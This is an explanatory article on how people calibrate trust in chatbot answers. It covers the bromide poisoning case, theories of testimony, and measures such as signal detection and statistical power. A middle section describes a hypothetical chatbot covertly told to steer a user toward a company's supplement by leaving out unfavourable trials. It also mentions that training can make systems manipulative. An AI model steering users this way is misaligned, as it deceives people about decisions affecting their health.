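# Trust in AI-generated claims and whether validation steps protect people from manipulation

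## What trust calibration, manipulation and validation steps are

Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a system's claims and how often those claims are right. Researchers studied the problem in automation well before chatbots existed, because operators can rely too much on a machine or ignore one that works. It has become an everyday problem now that people ask chatbots about illness, money and politics. Chatbots run on large language models, which learn statistical patterns from huge collections of text and generate answers in ordinary prose. Their answers are usually right, but some are wrong, and occasionally someone has instructed the system to mislead. A validation step is anything a user does, or has to do, to test a claim before accepting it, such as looking it up, asking for a source, thinking the question through first or asking a person who knows.

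### One health question in five stages

In August 2025 a medical journal published the case of a 60-year-old man who had decided to cut chloride out of his diet. He consulted ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, then bought sodium bromide online and ate it instead of table salt (sodium chloride). Three months later he was in an emergency department with paranoia and hallucinations. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that he was diagnosed with bromism, a syndrome caused by long overexposure to bromide. Illingworth's *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* gives his bromide level as 1,700 milligrams per litre, against an upper reference limit of 7.3.

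What ChatGPT told the man is less certain than the headlines suggest. Digital Trends' *Getting health advice from AI chatbots comes with a problem* says the chatbot told him to replace table salt with sodium bromide, but adds that his doctors could not see the conversation. The sentence that 404 Media's *Guy Gives Himself 19th Century Psychiatric Illness After Consulting With ChatGPT* quotes from the case report says only that he did it "after consultation with ChatGPT". This section therefore assumes that he asked what could replace table salt and that ChatGPT answered, without qualification, that sodium bromide would do. The case then goes through five stages.

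1. The claim arrives. The man has a sentence on a screen, and nothing in the sentence marks it as true or false.
2. He reads cues to its reliability. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, list the ones that language models supply in quantity: assertive phrasing, a confident tone, citations, a tidy structure. Models produce fabrications in the same fluent wording as facts, so these cues are poor evidence of truth. The man also had a cue of his own, since he had studied nutrition at college.
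3. He decides whether to check. Checking costs time and attention, and people short of both may simply go with the output. OpenAI's terms for its healthcare product, which Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* quotes, instruct users to "always verify the information provided". An instruction like that has an effect only through its uptake, the share of users who carry out a validation step when someone offers it to them.
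4. He checks. A pharmacist, or a search for the effects of eating bromide, would probably have ended the matter. Asking the same chatbot whether it was sure might not have.
5. He updates his belief and acts. Researchers measure the first half of this as belief shift, a person's rating of a statement after a conversation minus the rating before it. The second half was an online order.

Each stage can fail while the others work. A user may read the cues sensibly but never check the answer, or check it carefully against a page that repeats the mistake. Houston (2026), in *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?*, reports a test of five chatbots in which a fifth of the answers were "highly problematic". That rate is far too high for safety, but someone who checks every answer will find nothing gravely wrong four times in five, and may well stop checking.

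### Trust, reliance and where they part

Trust is an attitude, which psychologists mostly define as a willingness to be vulnerable to what another party does. Reliance is the act of adopting a system's claim or acting on it, whatever one says about trusting the system. Overreliance is accepting a claim when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting one when it is right. The man in the bromide case overrelied, and so did the lawyers Ibrahim and colleagues describe, who filed a court brief with six citations to cases that did not exist. Someone who has read about the bromide case, asks a chatbot about chest pain and dismisses its correct advice to call an ambulance has underrelied, possibly with worse consequences. Ibrahim and colleagues also count it as overreliance when people hand over decisions they ought to make themselves, which is harder to score because life choices and moral questions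 often have no agreed right answer.

A questionnaire on trust cannot stand in for a record of behaviour. In the classic model, a person judges how trustworthy a system is, forms an attitude of trust and then acts on it. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) explains that these steps are only loosely linked. Some people report trusting a system but do not use it, perhaps because the stakes feel too high. Others call AI advice untrustworthy but still revise their judgements to fit it. Ibrahim and colleagues add that people may rely on something they doubt for ordinary reasons, such as saving time or reducing workload. A warning that lowers people's trust ratings may therefore not change their behaviour.

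Everett and colleagues also distinguish between whether a system deserves trust and whether people think it does. Engineers can make a system more reliable, but they cannot build users' impressions of it, which form quickly and from small cues.

A user whose overall level of trust is exactly right may still be badly protected. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 80 of them right. A user who accepts 80 at random matches the system's accuracy but accepts, on average, 16 of the 20 wrong answers. This user lacks discrimination, the ability to accept right claims more often than wrong ones. If a warning frightens the user into accepting only 50 answers, still at random, the average number of wrong answers accepted falls to ten, but the number of right answers rejected rises from 16 to 40. The main question about any validation step is whether it improves discrimination or only changes how many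 answers people accept.

### Believing on another's word

Most of what people know comes from other people. Philosophers use the word "testimony" for every case of believing something on another's word, from a news report to a stranger's directions. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a framework paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, notes that everybody depends on the word of others because nobody has the time or capacity to master every subject. A chatbot's answer fits easily into this habit because it comes as a sentence in reply to a question. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) points out that users may treat such sentences as testimony-like inputs to their reasoning rather than as data to evaluate for themselves.

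The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out two classic views of when it is reasonable to believe what one hears. Reductionists, whose view goes back to David Hume, hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, that these reasons must not ultimately rest on other testimony, and that the hearer must have no outstanding reason for doubt. Non-reductionists, who trace their view to Thomas Reid, do not require positive reasons. They hold that a hearer may believe a claim by default unless there is reason to think it false or unlikely.

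Both views have well-known problems. If I need positive reasons to believe people in general, I may have to ask Bill whether Alice told the truth, then Carly whether Bill did, and so on, in a circle or without end. Requiring reasons only to believe this speaker on this occasion avoids the regress, but then a small child, who has independently confirmed almost nothing, seems unable to learn from a parent. Believing by default explains how the child can learn, but it also seems to permit believing an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website if nothing counts against the post. Some philosophers combine the two views, so that the hearer needs modest reasons and the speaker must in fact be reliable.

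Chatbots pose problems both for the view that trust needs positive reasons and for the view that belief should be the default. A friend's record on one subject is weak evidence about another, and a chatbot covers every subject in the same even voice, so a good experience with its recipes is weak evidence about its toxicology. The positive reasons a user can cite are often themselves testimony from the company or the press. Some of that press coverage may itself be AI-generated, since Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate that AI generated all or part of about 9% of US news articles. Reid grounded default belief in human nature: people tend to tell the truth, tend to believe what they hear and have some sense of when a speaker deserves distrust. But the tendency to tell the truth is a fact about people, and the sense of when to distrust developed around people, so neither necessarily applies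 to chatbots.

Several philosophers deny that a chatbot's output is testimony. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, follow Robert Brandom in treating assertion as an act for which the speaker answers. Brandom's example is a two-year-old who walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire, but makes no move to grab a favourite toy and flee. The child has not claimed anything. They argue that a machine cannot answer for its words either, because nobody can hold it responsible, so its statements give no reason for belief until a person accepts responsibility for them. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, reach a related result by setting two requirements for assertion. The output must have the function of describing the world, and the speaker must be open to sanction by those it talks to. Further training for correctness may meet the first requirement but does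 not meet the second. Fricker (2023), in *Real and Fake Testimony*, calls all such output fake testimony.

One reply is that a thermometer's readings are excellent reasons for belief even though nobody can punish a thermometer for being wrong. Marchal and colleagues hold roughly this view, that a system need not understand or intend anything as long as it tracks the truth reliably. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, objects that accounts of instruments deal with gauges and indicator lights and say little about the content of sentences, and he proposes a third category, technology-based beliefs. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) argues from practice that people who reason from AI outputs and base decisions on them have already granted those outputs some standing, and should evaluate them by the procedures they apply to other testimony.

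For someone deciding whether to eat sodium bromide, a system's reliability would seem to be enough reason to trust it, if they knew how reliable it was on that subject. Sceptics still have a practical point, because a doctor who gives dangerous advice can lose a licence, and patients who know nothing about medicine can rely on that. A chatbot faces no comparable penalty. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) adds that a language model inherits the content of people's testimony without the standing of a testifier. It predicts that training preserves the style of a body of writing more consistently than the record of who said what, so an answer may sound like a medical textbook without naming one.

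### Error, persuasion and manipulation

A woman whose doctor has prescribed tablets for high blood pressure asks a chatbot whether to start them. In one version of this case, the chatbot confuses two drugs and gives her the wrong dose. This is honest error, meaning that nobody intended it. In a second version, the chatbot openly recommends the tablets and gives reasons that she can weigh and reject. This is persuasion, which covers any attempt to change beliefs or behaviour, including fair argument. In a third version, the company behind the chatbot sells a herbal supplement and has instructed the chatbot to steer users towards it without mentioning the connection. The chatbot lists real side effects of the tablets and cites a small, real trial in which the supplement lowered blood pressure, but leaves out the larger trials that found no effect.

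The third case is manipulation, which means covertly steering a person's beliefs or decisions towards a hidden aim. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) defines AI manipulation in nearly these terms and stresses that it does not require malicious intent. Training that rewards agreeable answers can leave a system with a tendency to steer people without anyone instructing it to.

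If the woman looks up every sentence and each one passes, her conclusion that the supplement is the better choice is still unfounded. The fault lies in what the chatbot selected, and checking its claims one at a time can't reveal a trial it never mentioned. She would do better to put the whole question to a source with no stake in the answer, or to find out who runs the chatbot and what they sell. However, omission alone doesn't prove a hidden aim. When Illingworth asked four chatbots the salt question in October 2026, none repeated the bromide mistake, and the remaining complaint was about what the answers left out.

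Detection is also not enough on its own. A person who learns that a claim is wrong can replace it with the right one. Smith and colleagues observe that a person who learns that a chatbot is manipulating her has no such replacement at hand and does not yet know which parts of its advice to keep. She may reject all of it, including the good parts.

### Three kinds of protective step

Designers and teachers have tried many protections, and they sort fairly well by what they ask of the user.

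Some validation steps give the user information and depend on the user reading it. They include warnings, labels on AI-written text, links to sources, indicators of certainty and disclosures of a hidden incentive. They work mainly at the second stage of the chain, by giving the user a better cue alongside the poor ones. A source link also supplies material for the fourth stage.

Other validation steps, usually called cognitive forcing, make users think before they see or adopt the system's answer, for instance by requiring them to give their own answer first. These designs remove the user's control over the third stage, and they require the same effort whether the system's answer is right or wrong.

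Training happens before the user sees the claim. It includes general lessons in how AI systems work and fail, and inoculation, which prepares people by showing them weakened examples of misleading arguments or tactics. The effects of training have to last until the user needs them and carry over to tactics the lesson did not include.

Real designs often combine required and optional steps. The interface that Smith and colleagues built interrupts the conversation with a notice that users cannot skip, then lets them open an explanation of each manipulative tactic if they wish.

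All of these protections leave the final check to the user. Marchal and colleagues want the system and the institutions around it to do much of the work earlier. They focus on what they call epistemic AI agents, which pursue knowledge-related goals without sustained human input and shape the information other people rely on. They want such an agent to meet three requirements. It should demonstrate its competence in tests on each subject before wide release. It should behave as an intellectually virtuous person would, which includes admitting the limits of its knowledge. Its claims should also be falsifiable, so on request it should produce an audit trail showing the evidence, the weight it gave to conflicting findings, and the conditions under which its conclusion would fail.

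That last requirement is the one that would help the woman with the blood-pressure tablets, because a faithful list of the evidence considered would expose the missing trials. It is also the furthest from being met. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that the reasoning current models display can be a plausible story produced to fit an answer that was already fixed, and that methods for looking inside a model may not scale to the largest ones. The paper sets out a programme and reports no experiments of its own, and it comes from a company that builds these systems.

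They would surround the agent with technical records of who made a piece of content and under whose authority, protected collections of human-vetted knowledge, and a population better at questioning what it reads. To improve that questioning, they recommend both education and interface design, including visual markers that distinguish, for example, a claim based on peer-reviewed consensus from one that a model pieced together from blogs. They acknowledge that users faced with a long explanation may ignore it, or may trust the answer more because an explanation is there.

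## How trust calibration is measured

To find out whether a marker, an explanation or a warning helps, researchers have to show people both right and wrong answers and count how many of each they accept. The count gives two rates:

H = right answers accepted ÷ right answers shown

F = wrong answers accepted ÷ wrong answers shown

F is the rate of overreliance, and 1 − H is the rate of underreliance. An ideal protective step lowers F without changing H. Many studies report other measures, some of which can change even when people get no better or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

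### First answers, advice and switches

In the usual experiment, people answer a question alone, see the AI system's answer, and can then revise their own. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found this two-step procedure in 20 of them. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for some simple measures based on it. The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the system's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the system's answer. Neither measure accounts for whether the system was right, so someone who switches to ten wrong answers gets the same score as someone who switches to ten right ones.

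For numerical estimates there is weight of advice, which expresses how far a person moves from a first answer towards the advice:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a woman guesses that a meal has 400 calories, a chatbot estimates 600, and she settles on 550. Her weight of advice is 150 ÷ 200, or 0.75, whether the meal really has 600 calories or 350.

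Schemmer and colleagues brought correctness back in 2023 with two ratios, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out:

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = switches to right advice ÷ cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = refusals of wrong advice ÷ cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong

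Both ratios include only cases where the advice could have changed the outcome. If a user and the system independently pick the same right answer, a plain acceptance rate counts this as acceptance, even though the user may not have relied on the system.

Raees and Papangelis list the eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer, each of them right or wrong, and four of them appear in neither ratio. In one of these, a person starts out wrong, gets wrong advice and stays wrong. Leaving out this case is a serious omission in studies of chatbots, since people often consult one because they have no good answer of their own. Asking for a first answer is also a mild form of cognitive forcing, so participants may behave more carefully in the experiment than they do at home.

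The ratios can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR compared with explanations that only pointed to features of the case, but lowered RSR compared with no explanation. People seem to have followed more of the AI's advice, both correct and incorrect, so reporting only RAIR would have made the examples look like an improvement.

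### Sensitivity and the readiness to accept

Signal detection theory gives one number for how well people tell right answers from wrong ones and another for how readily they accept answers in general. It supposes that every answer strikes the user as more or less believable. Right answers seem more believable on average, but the two groups overlap, and in the simplest version each follows a bell curve of the same width. The user sets a cut-off and accepts whatever seems more believable than that. Sensitivity, or d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off. Both follow from H and F:

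d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains that d′ = 0 means no ability to tell the two groups apart. A negative c means a general readiness to accept, and a positive c means a general reluctance.

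Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied signal detection theory to ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfake videos and fake hotel reviews. When the AI was right and contradicted a person's first answer, people adopted its advice 34% of the time. When it was wrong and contradicted a correct first answer, they adopted its advice 20% of the time. Those averages give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, which means that people were weak at telling good advice from bad and reluctant to change their answers.

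On the hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%, barely better than chance. People were reluctant to take the AI's advice, and would have made better decisions by taking more of it, even if they got no better at telling correct advice from incorrect. Changing the overall level of trust can therefore help if that level was badly wrong to begin with.

The formulas fail when somebody accepts all or none of a group, because z(100%) and z(0%) are infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which uses d′ to score how well people tell AI teammates from human ones, applies a common correction by adding 0.5 to the number accepted and 1 to the number shown. Individual scores on short tests are coarse. With this correction, someone who judges four right and four wrong answers perfectly scores 2.56, and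 a single mistake lowers the score to 1.81.

### One user and three changes

Take a user who accepts 92.7% of right answers and 79.8% of wrong ones, the rates that Shaw and Nave recorded when people chose to consult a chatbot rigged to be wrong about half the time. Here z(H) is 1.45 and z(F) is 0.83, so d′ is about 0.62 and c about −1.14. This user is not much better at discriminating than Berger and colleagues' participants but far readier to accept. (The comparison is rough, because Berger and colleagues' rates leave out the cases where the person already agreed with the AI.)

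Suppose the user now receives 100 answers, of which 80 are right. The user judges correctly by accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one. On average, the user accepts 74.2 right answers and rejects 4.0 wrong ones, for a total of 78.2 correct judgements. Accepting every answer would have produced 80. The table compares three changes.

| | Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | d′ | c | Correct judgements in 100 |
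|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protective step | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0.62 | −1.14 | 78.2 |
| Step that lowers both rates by ten points | 82.7% | 69.8% | 0.42 | −0.73 | 72.2 |
| Step that lowers only acceptance of wrong answers, by ten points | 92.7% | 69.8% | 0.94 | −0.99 | 80.2 |
| Blanket distrust | 0% | 0% | no value | no value | 20.0 |

Each of the ten-point steps stops two wrong answers that users previously accepted, so a study that counted only accepted errors would score the steps equally. But the step that lowers acceptance of both right and wrong answers also makes the user reject eight right ones, which leaves six fewer correct judgements than with no protection. Rejecting every answer would stop all the errors but misjudge the 80 answers in 100 that are right.

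Percentages can mislead even when a study reports both rates. Suppose a warning leaves d′ unchanged but moves the criterion by half a standard deviation. Acceptance of right answers falls from 92.7% to 83.0%, acceptance of wrong answers falls from 79.8% to 63.1%, and correct judgements fall to 73.8%. The user is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the warning looks selective because it cut wrong acceptances by nearly 17 points and right ones by under ten. The drops differ because 92.7% lies further out in the tail of its curve, where the same shift in the criterion crosses fewer answers.

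Whether a step pays depends on how often the system is right. If p is the share of right answers, then

Share of correct judgements = p × H + (1 − p) × (1 − F)

A step that lowers both rates therefore increases correct judgements only if F falls by more than p ÷ (1 − p) times as much as H. The required ratio is 4 for a system that is right 80% of the time and 19 for one that is right 95% of the time, so the better the system, the harder it is for a step to prevent enough errors to make up for the right answers it leads people to reject. When half the answers are wrong, as in many experiments, the ratio is only 1. The warning that only moved the criterion would then raise correct judgements from about 56 in 100 to about 60, which would look like a benefit. With a system that is right 80% of the time, the same warning reduces correct judgements.

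These counts weight every mistake equally. If accepting a wrong answer does more than about 4.6 times the harm of rejecting a right one, the user in the table is better off with blanket distrust than with no protection. The harm from accepting a wrong drug dose may well exceed that ratio, but the harm from accepting a wrong release date for a film does not.

Overall scores hide such trade-offs in real data too. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to the AI's advice raised the score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference chance could easily explain. The score rose because people followed right advice more often, and the paper warns against interpreting the gain as a better ability to tell right advice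 from wrong. Final accuracy has the same weakness, yet it is the most widely used measure in the studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, appearing in 16 of the 22.

### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

Instead of a yes or no, researchers can ask people how likely an answer is to be right. They then sort the answers into bins by stated confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the weighted average of the differences:

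ECE = Σ (nₖ ÷ N) × |confidenceₖ − accuracyₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of answers in bin k and N is the total. If someone is 90% sure of 50 answers, of which 40 are right, and 60% sure of another 50, of which 30 are right, the error is ½ × 0.10 + ½ × 0, or 0.05. The error does not show direction, so a given value may reflect overconfidence, underconfidence or a mixture.

Discrimination in confidence ratings is measured separately, by the area under the curve (AUC). AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A person can be perfectly calibrated and still discriminate no better than chance. For example, someone who is 80% sure of every answer from a system that is right 80% of the time has a calibration error of zero and an AUC of 0.5.

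*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) uses the two scores to define two gaps. The calibration gap is the difference between people's confidence in a model's answers and the model's internal confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to the answer it gives. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well the two kinds of confidence separate right answers from wrong ones. The study tested GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, so its figures describe systems several generations old.

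In the experiments, 301 participants in the United States each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. With the models' ordinary explanations, people's AUC was between 0.59 and 0.60, while the models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The internal confidence therefore contained information about the models' errors that the explanations did not convey. Under the equal-bell-curve assumption, the AUCs convert to a d′ of roughly 0.3 to 0.4 for people and 0.9 to 1.1 for the models.

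For a second set of participants, the researchers varied the length of the models' explanations and had each one open with a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. Participants were more confident in an answer when the wording expressed more certainty and when the explanation was longer. However, longer explanations did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for replies that gave only the answer and the statement of certainty. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's internal confidence.

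That last result comes from a simulation on ratings already collected, which is weaker evidence than a trial in which people use such a system. It also did not make people's own final answers more accurate. Most participants lacked the knowledge to do better than the model, and in 82% of cases they chose the answer its explanation supported. The overconfidence should also be treated with care, because the researchers chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence. The models got only 50% to 63% of these questions right, so people used to better answers would look overconfident.

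Later work gives little reason to think that displaying uncertainty or adding explanations will by itself close the discrimination gap. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with AI answers, four right and four wrong, and showed some participants the model's uncertainty about single words, reasoning steps or the whole answer. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy, and the word-by-word version made people agree with the AI more. Berger and colleagues looked at 16 experimental conditions in which the AI explained its judgement and found no clear overall pattern in either sensitivity or criterion.

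*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) shows mathematically that a less accurate model can lead people to better decisions than a more accurate one if its confidence better distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. For this to work in practice, the model's confidence has to reach users in a form they understand and act on.

### When trust falls and behaviour does not

Trust questionnaires partly predict behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported more reliance on the system also followed its advice more often, with a correlation of 0.425. Squaring the correlation shows that self-reports account for about 18% of the variation in following advice. Because this result compares different people, it does not show that a drop in one person's rating would bring a matching drop in how often they accept advice.

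A warning might lower users' trust ratings without changing their behaviour much, because users accept any answer that seems likely enough to be right. Suppose a user's threshold is 50%, and a warning takes 15 points off their confidence in every answer. An answer that seemed 90% likely to be right now seems 75% likely, and the user still accepts it. The only answers the user newly rejects are those that seemed between 50% and 65% likely before the warning. If fluent prose had already made most of the chatbot's answers seem very likely to be right, average trust falls by 15 points but the user still accepts nearly all the same answers.

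Trust ratings can also differ from reliance because questionnaire respondents usually rate the system in general, whereas people decide whether to rely on a particular answer, given the alternatives available. In addition, participants who have just read a warning can guess whether the experimenter expects their ratings to rise or fall.

Villavicencio and colleagues found a related split. Showing people uncertainty scores for the AI's whole answer or for each reasoning step made them less confident in their own answers, but did not measurably change how often they agreed with the AI. The ratings measured confidence in one's own answer rather than trust in the system, but anyone who had collected only the ratings would have concluded that the displays made people more cautious.

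### Belief shift when every claim misleads

Studies of persuasion and manipulation often report belief shift instead of whether participants accept an AI's claim. Belief shift is a participant's rating of a statement after a conversation minus their rating before it.

Suppose a chatbot argues for a false statement, and average agreement rises by 15 points, from 40 to 55 on a 100-point scale. In a second group, which saw a warning first, agreement rises by only 6 points. The warning seems to have protected people, who may have spotted the bad arguments or may have discounted whatever the chatbot said. Researchers cannot tell which from a study that contains only misleading conversations.

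Distinguishing general distrust from better discrimination requires a third and fourth group, one warned and one not, who talk to a chatbot that argues honestly for a true statement. If the average shift toward that statement is 15 without the warning and 6 with it, the warning made people harder to persuade whether the statement was true or false. If the shift is 15 in both groups, the warning made people better at telling good arguments from bad. The measure is the average shift on true statements minus the average shift on false ones among people who were warned. If their shift on false statements is 6, the difference is 0 for general distrust and 9 for better discrimination. The statements need similar starting levels of agreement, since agreement that begins at 95 has little room to rise.

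A study in which every claim is misleading gives a false-alarm rate (F) but no hit rate (H), so it yields neither d′ nor c. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 77 people solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip with a chatbot whose replies contained planted misinformation in every task. They scored overreliance by how much of the misinformation appeared in the final work. Their aim was to find habits that go with overreliance, such as copying whole sections and skipping the instructions. The design suits that aim but would not suit a test of calibration, because a participant who ignored the chatbot altogether would have avoided every planted error.

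### Answers that people accept in part

All these measures work best when the system gives one answer and the user either accepts or rejects it. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that chatbots seldom work that way. A reply may be partly right, the user may keep one paragraph and rewrite another, and a suggestion early in a conversation may shape decisions many turns later. They propose measuring how much of the chatbot's text remains in the user's final version, how often users click on sources, and whether people achieved their goals, if necessary days or weeks afterwards.

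Text overlap has the same weakness as the switch fraction, since it measures how much people took and not whether it was right. Outcomes avoid that problem but depend on many things besides the chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest controlled studies that plant errors and compare how often people rely on claims with how often those claims are correct. This method comes closest to measuring the two acceptance rates. If a chatbot's travel plan contains ten checkable facts and the researcher has falsified three, H is the share of the seven correct facts that the user keeps and F is the share of the three false ones, provided the user's final plan shows which facts were kept.

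## What studies with few participants can show

Even a good measure gives an unreliable answer when few people take part. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers about experiments on how access to AI changes what people can do. The 16 studies discussed in the interviews had from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. Experiments on protective steps are often no larger. One study of disclaimers had 52 participants, and one trial of training had 151. Whether such numbers are enough depends on the size of the effect, how much people vary, and what the researchers want to find out.

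### Power and the rule of sixteen

Researchers use Cohen's d to compare effects measured on different scales. It is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation, and is not the same as the d′ of signal detection. If belief ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and a warned group's average is 10 points lower than an unwarned group's, d is 0.5.

Two groups will differ a little even if the warning does nothing, because people differ. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. Power is the probability that a study reaches significance when there is a real effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which leads to a simple rule:

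People per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 16 ÷ d²

The rule comes from the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the measured difference. With n people per group, the standard error is √(2 ÷ n) standard deviations. A result must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true effect must be 0.84 standard errors further out. Columbia University's *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* derives the rule, and Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared over D-Squared*, recommended memorising it.

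A study needs four times as many people to detect an effect half as large. Detecting an effect of 0.5 takes 64 people per group, and detecting an effect of 0.35 takes about 130.

### Twenty people in each group

Suppose 20 people see a warning and 20 do not. The standard error is √(2 ÷ 20), or 0.316. The observed d must exceed about 0.64 to be significant, because samples this small need slightly more than 1.96 standard errors. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, give the formula for power, where D is the true effect, s is the standard error and Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x:

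Power = 1 − Φ(1.96 − D ÷ s) + Φ(−1.96 − D ÷ s)

If the warning's true effect is 0.5, power is about one third, so about two out of three such studies would find no significant difference even though the warning works fairly well.

The 95% interval extends about 0.6 on either side of the estimate, so an observed effect of 0.3 is compatible with anything from a harm of 0.3 to a benefit of 0.9. In a study this size, "no significant effect" usually means that the researchers could not tell whether there was an effect.

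Significant results from small studies have a different problem. If the true effect is 0.3, the study can only detect it when chance has at least doubled it, because nothing below 0.64 counts. Gelman and Carlin distinguish two kinds of error among significant results. A Type S error is an estimate with the wrong sign, such as a warning that seems to increase belief when it really reduces it. A Type M error is an estimate of the wrong magnitude, which they express as an exaggeration ratio, the average size of significant estimates divided by the true effect. For 20 people per group, a normal approximation gives these values:

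| True effect (d) | Power | Significant results with the wrong sign | Exaggeration ratio | People per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% | 5% | 3.8 | 400 |
| 0.3 | 16% | 1% | 2.6 | 178 |
| 0.5 | 35% | under 0.1% | 1.7 | 64 |
| 0.8 | 72% | almost none | 1.2 | 25 |

Whether a study is small depends on the size of the effect it measures. Gelman and Carlin's main example is a survey of 2,972 people, in which 56% of the most attractive parents' first children were girls, against 48% for everyone else. The difference was significant, with a standard error of 3.3 percentage points. But the established influences on the sex ratio mostly shift it by about one point or less. If the true difference were one point, 19% of significant results from this design would have the wrong sign, and on average the significant results would be eight times too large.

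A power calculation needs a plausible effect size from outside the study. Using the study's own estimate is circular, because a small study reaches significance only when its estimate is large, and a large estimate makes the study's power look adequate.

Statisticians disagree about how useful these two errors are. Lakens (2025), in the post *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”*, calls the idea of a Type S error incoherent. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, which he wrote with colleagues, recommends other tools, including the critical effect size, the smallest observed effect that would be significant. Gelman replied below the post that he still recommends using both errors regularly. The dispute changes little for a reader of small experiments, because the critical effect size here is the same 0.64. A reader who expects an effect of about 0.3 can therefore see that any significant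 estimate will be too high.

### Many ratings from the same people

The disclaimer study collected 378 ratings from its 52 participants, about seven each. Someone who distrusts chatbots will tend to give all seven answers low marks, so that person's second rating adds less information than a stranger's would. When a study compares groups of people, the ratings are worth roughly

Effective number = total ratings ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

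where m is the number of ratings per person and ρ is the correlation between ratings by the same person. If ρ is 0.5, the 378 ratings are worth about 91 independent ones, and if ρ is 1 they are worth 52. Treating them as 378 when ρ is 0.5 makes the standard error half as large as it should be. Chance alone would then produce a "significant" difference about a third of the time. The choice of answers matters too, since if everyone rates the same seven, another seven might give a different result.

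A study needs fewer participants when each person experiences both conditions, because subtracting one score from the other largely cancels out personal habits. The total number of people needed for 80% power is then about 16 × (1 − r) ÷ d², where r is the correlation between a person's two scores and d is the effect size in standard deviations. With r at 0.5, 32 people are enough to detect an effect of 0.5, whereas two separate groups would need 128 in total. The drawback is that a warning can influence the answers that come after it. Randomising the order of the conditions balances out practice and fatigue but does not prevent this influence.

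Having each participant judge both true and false claims is especially valuable for testing whether a warning helps people tell them apart, because it reduces the number of participants needed. If four separate groups judge true or false claims with or without a warning, detecting a difference of 0.5 between the warning's effects on true and false claims takes about 512 people (128 per group), because both effects are measured with error. Detecting a drop of 0.5 in belief in the false claims alone takes 128 people in total. A small study is therefore much more likely to find that a warning lowers belief than to show whether it lowers belief in false claims more than in true ones.

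### Problems that more participants do not fix

If researchers test ten independent outcomes at the 5% level and nothing has any effect, they have a 40% chance of at least one significant result. Related questions usually produce related answers, which lowers that figure somewhat. To reduce this risk, researchers can choose one main outcome in advance or set a stricter threshold, but a stricter threshold makes real effects harder to detect in a small study. Dividing the 5% among ten tests would cut the power of the 20-per-group study from 35% to about 11% for an effect of 0.5.

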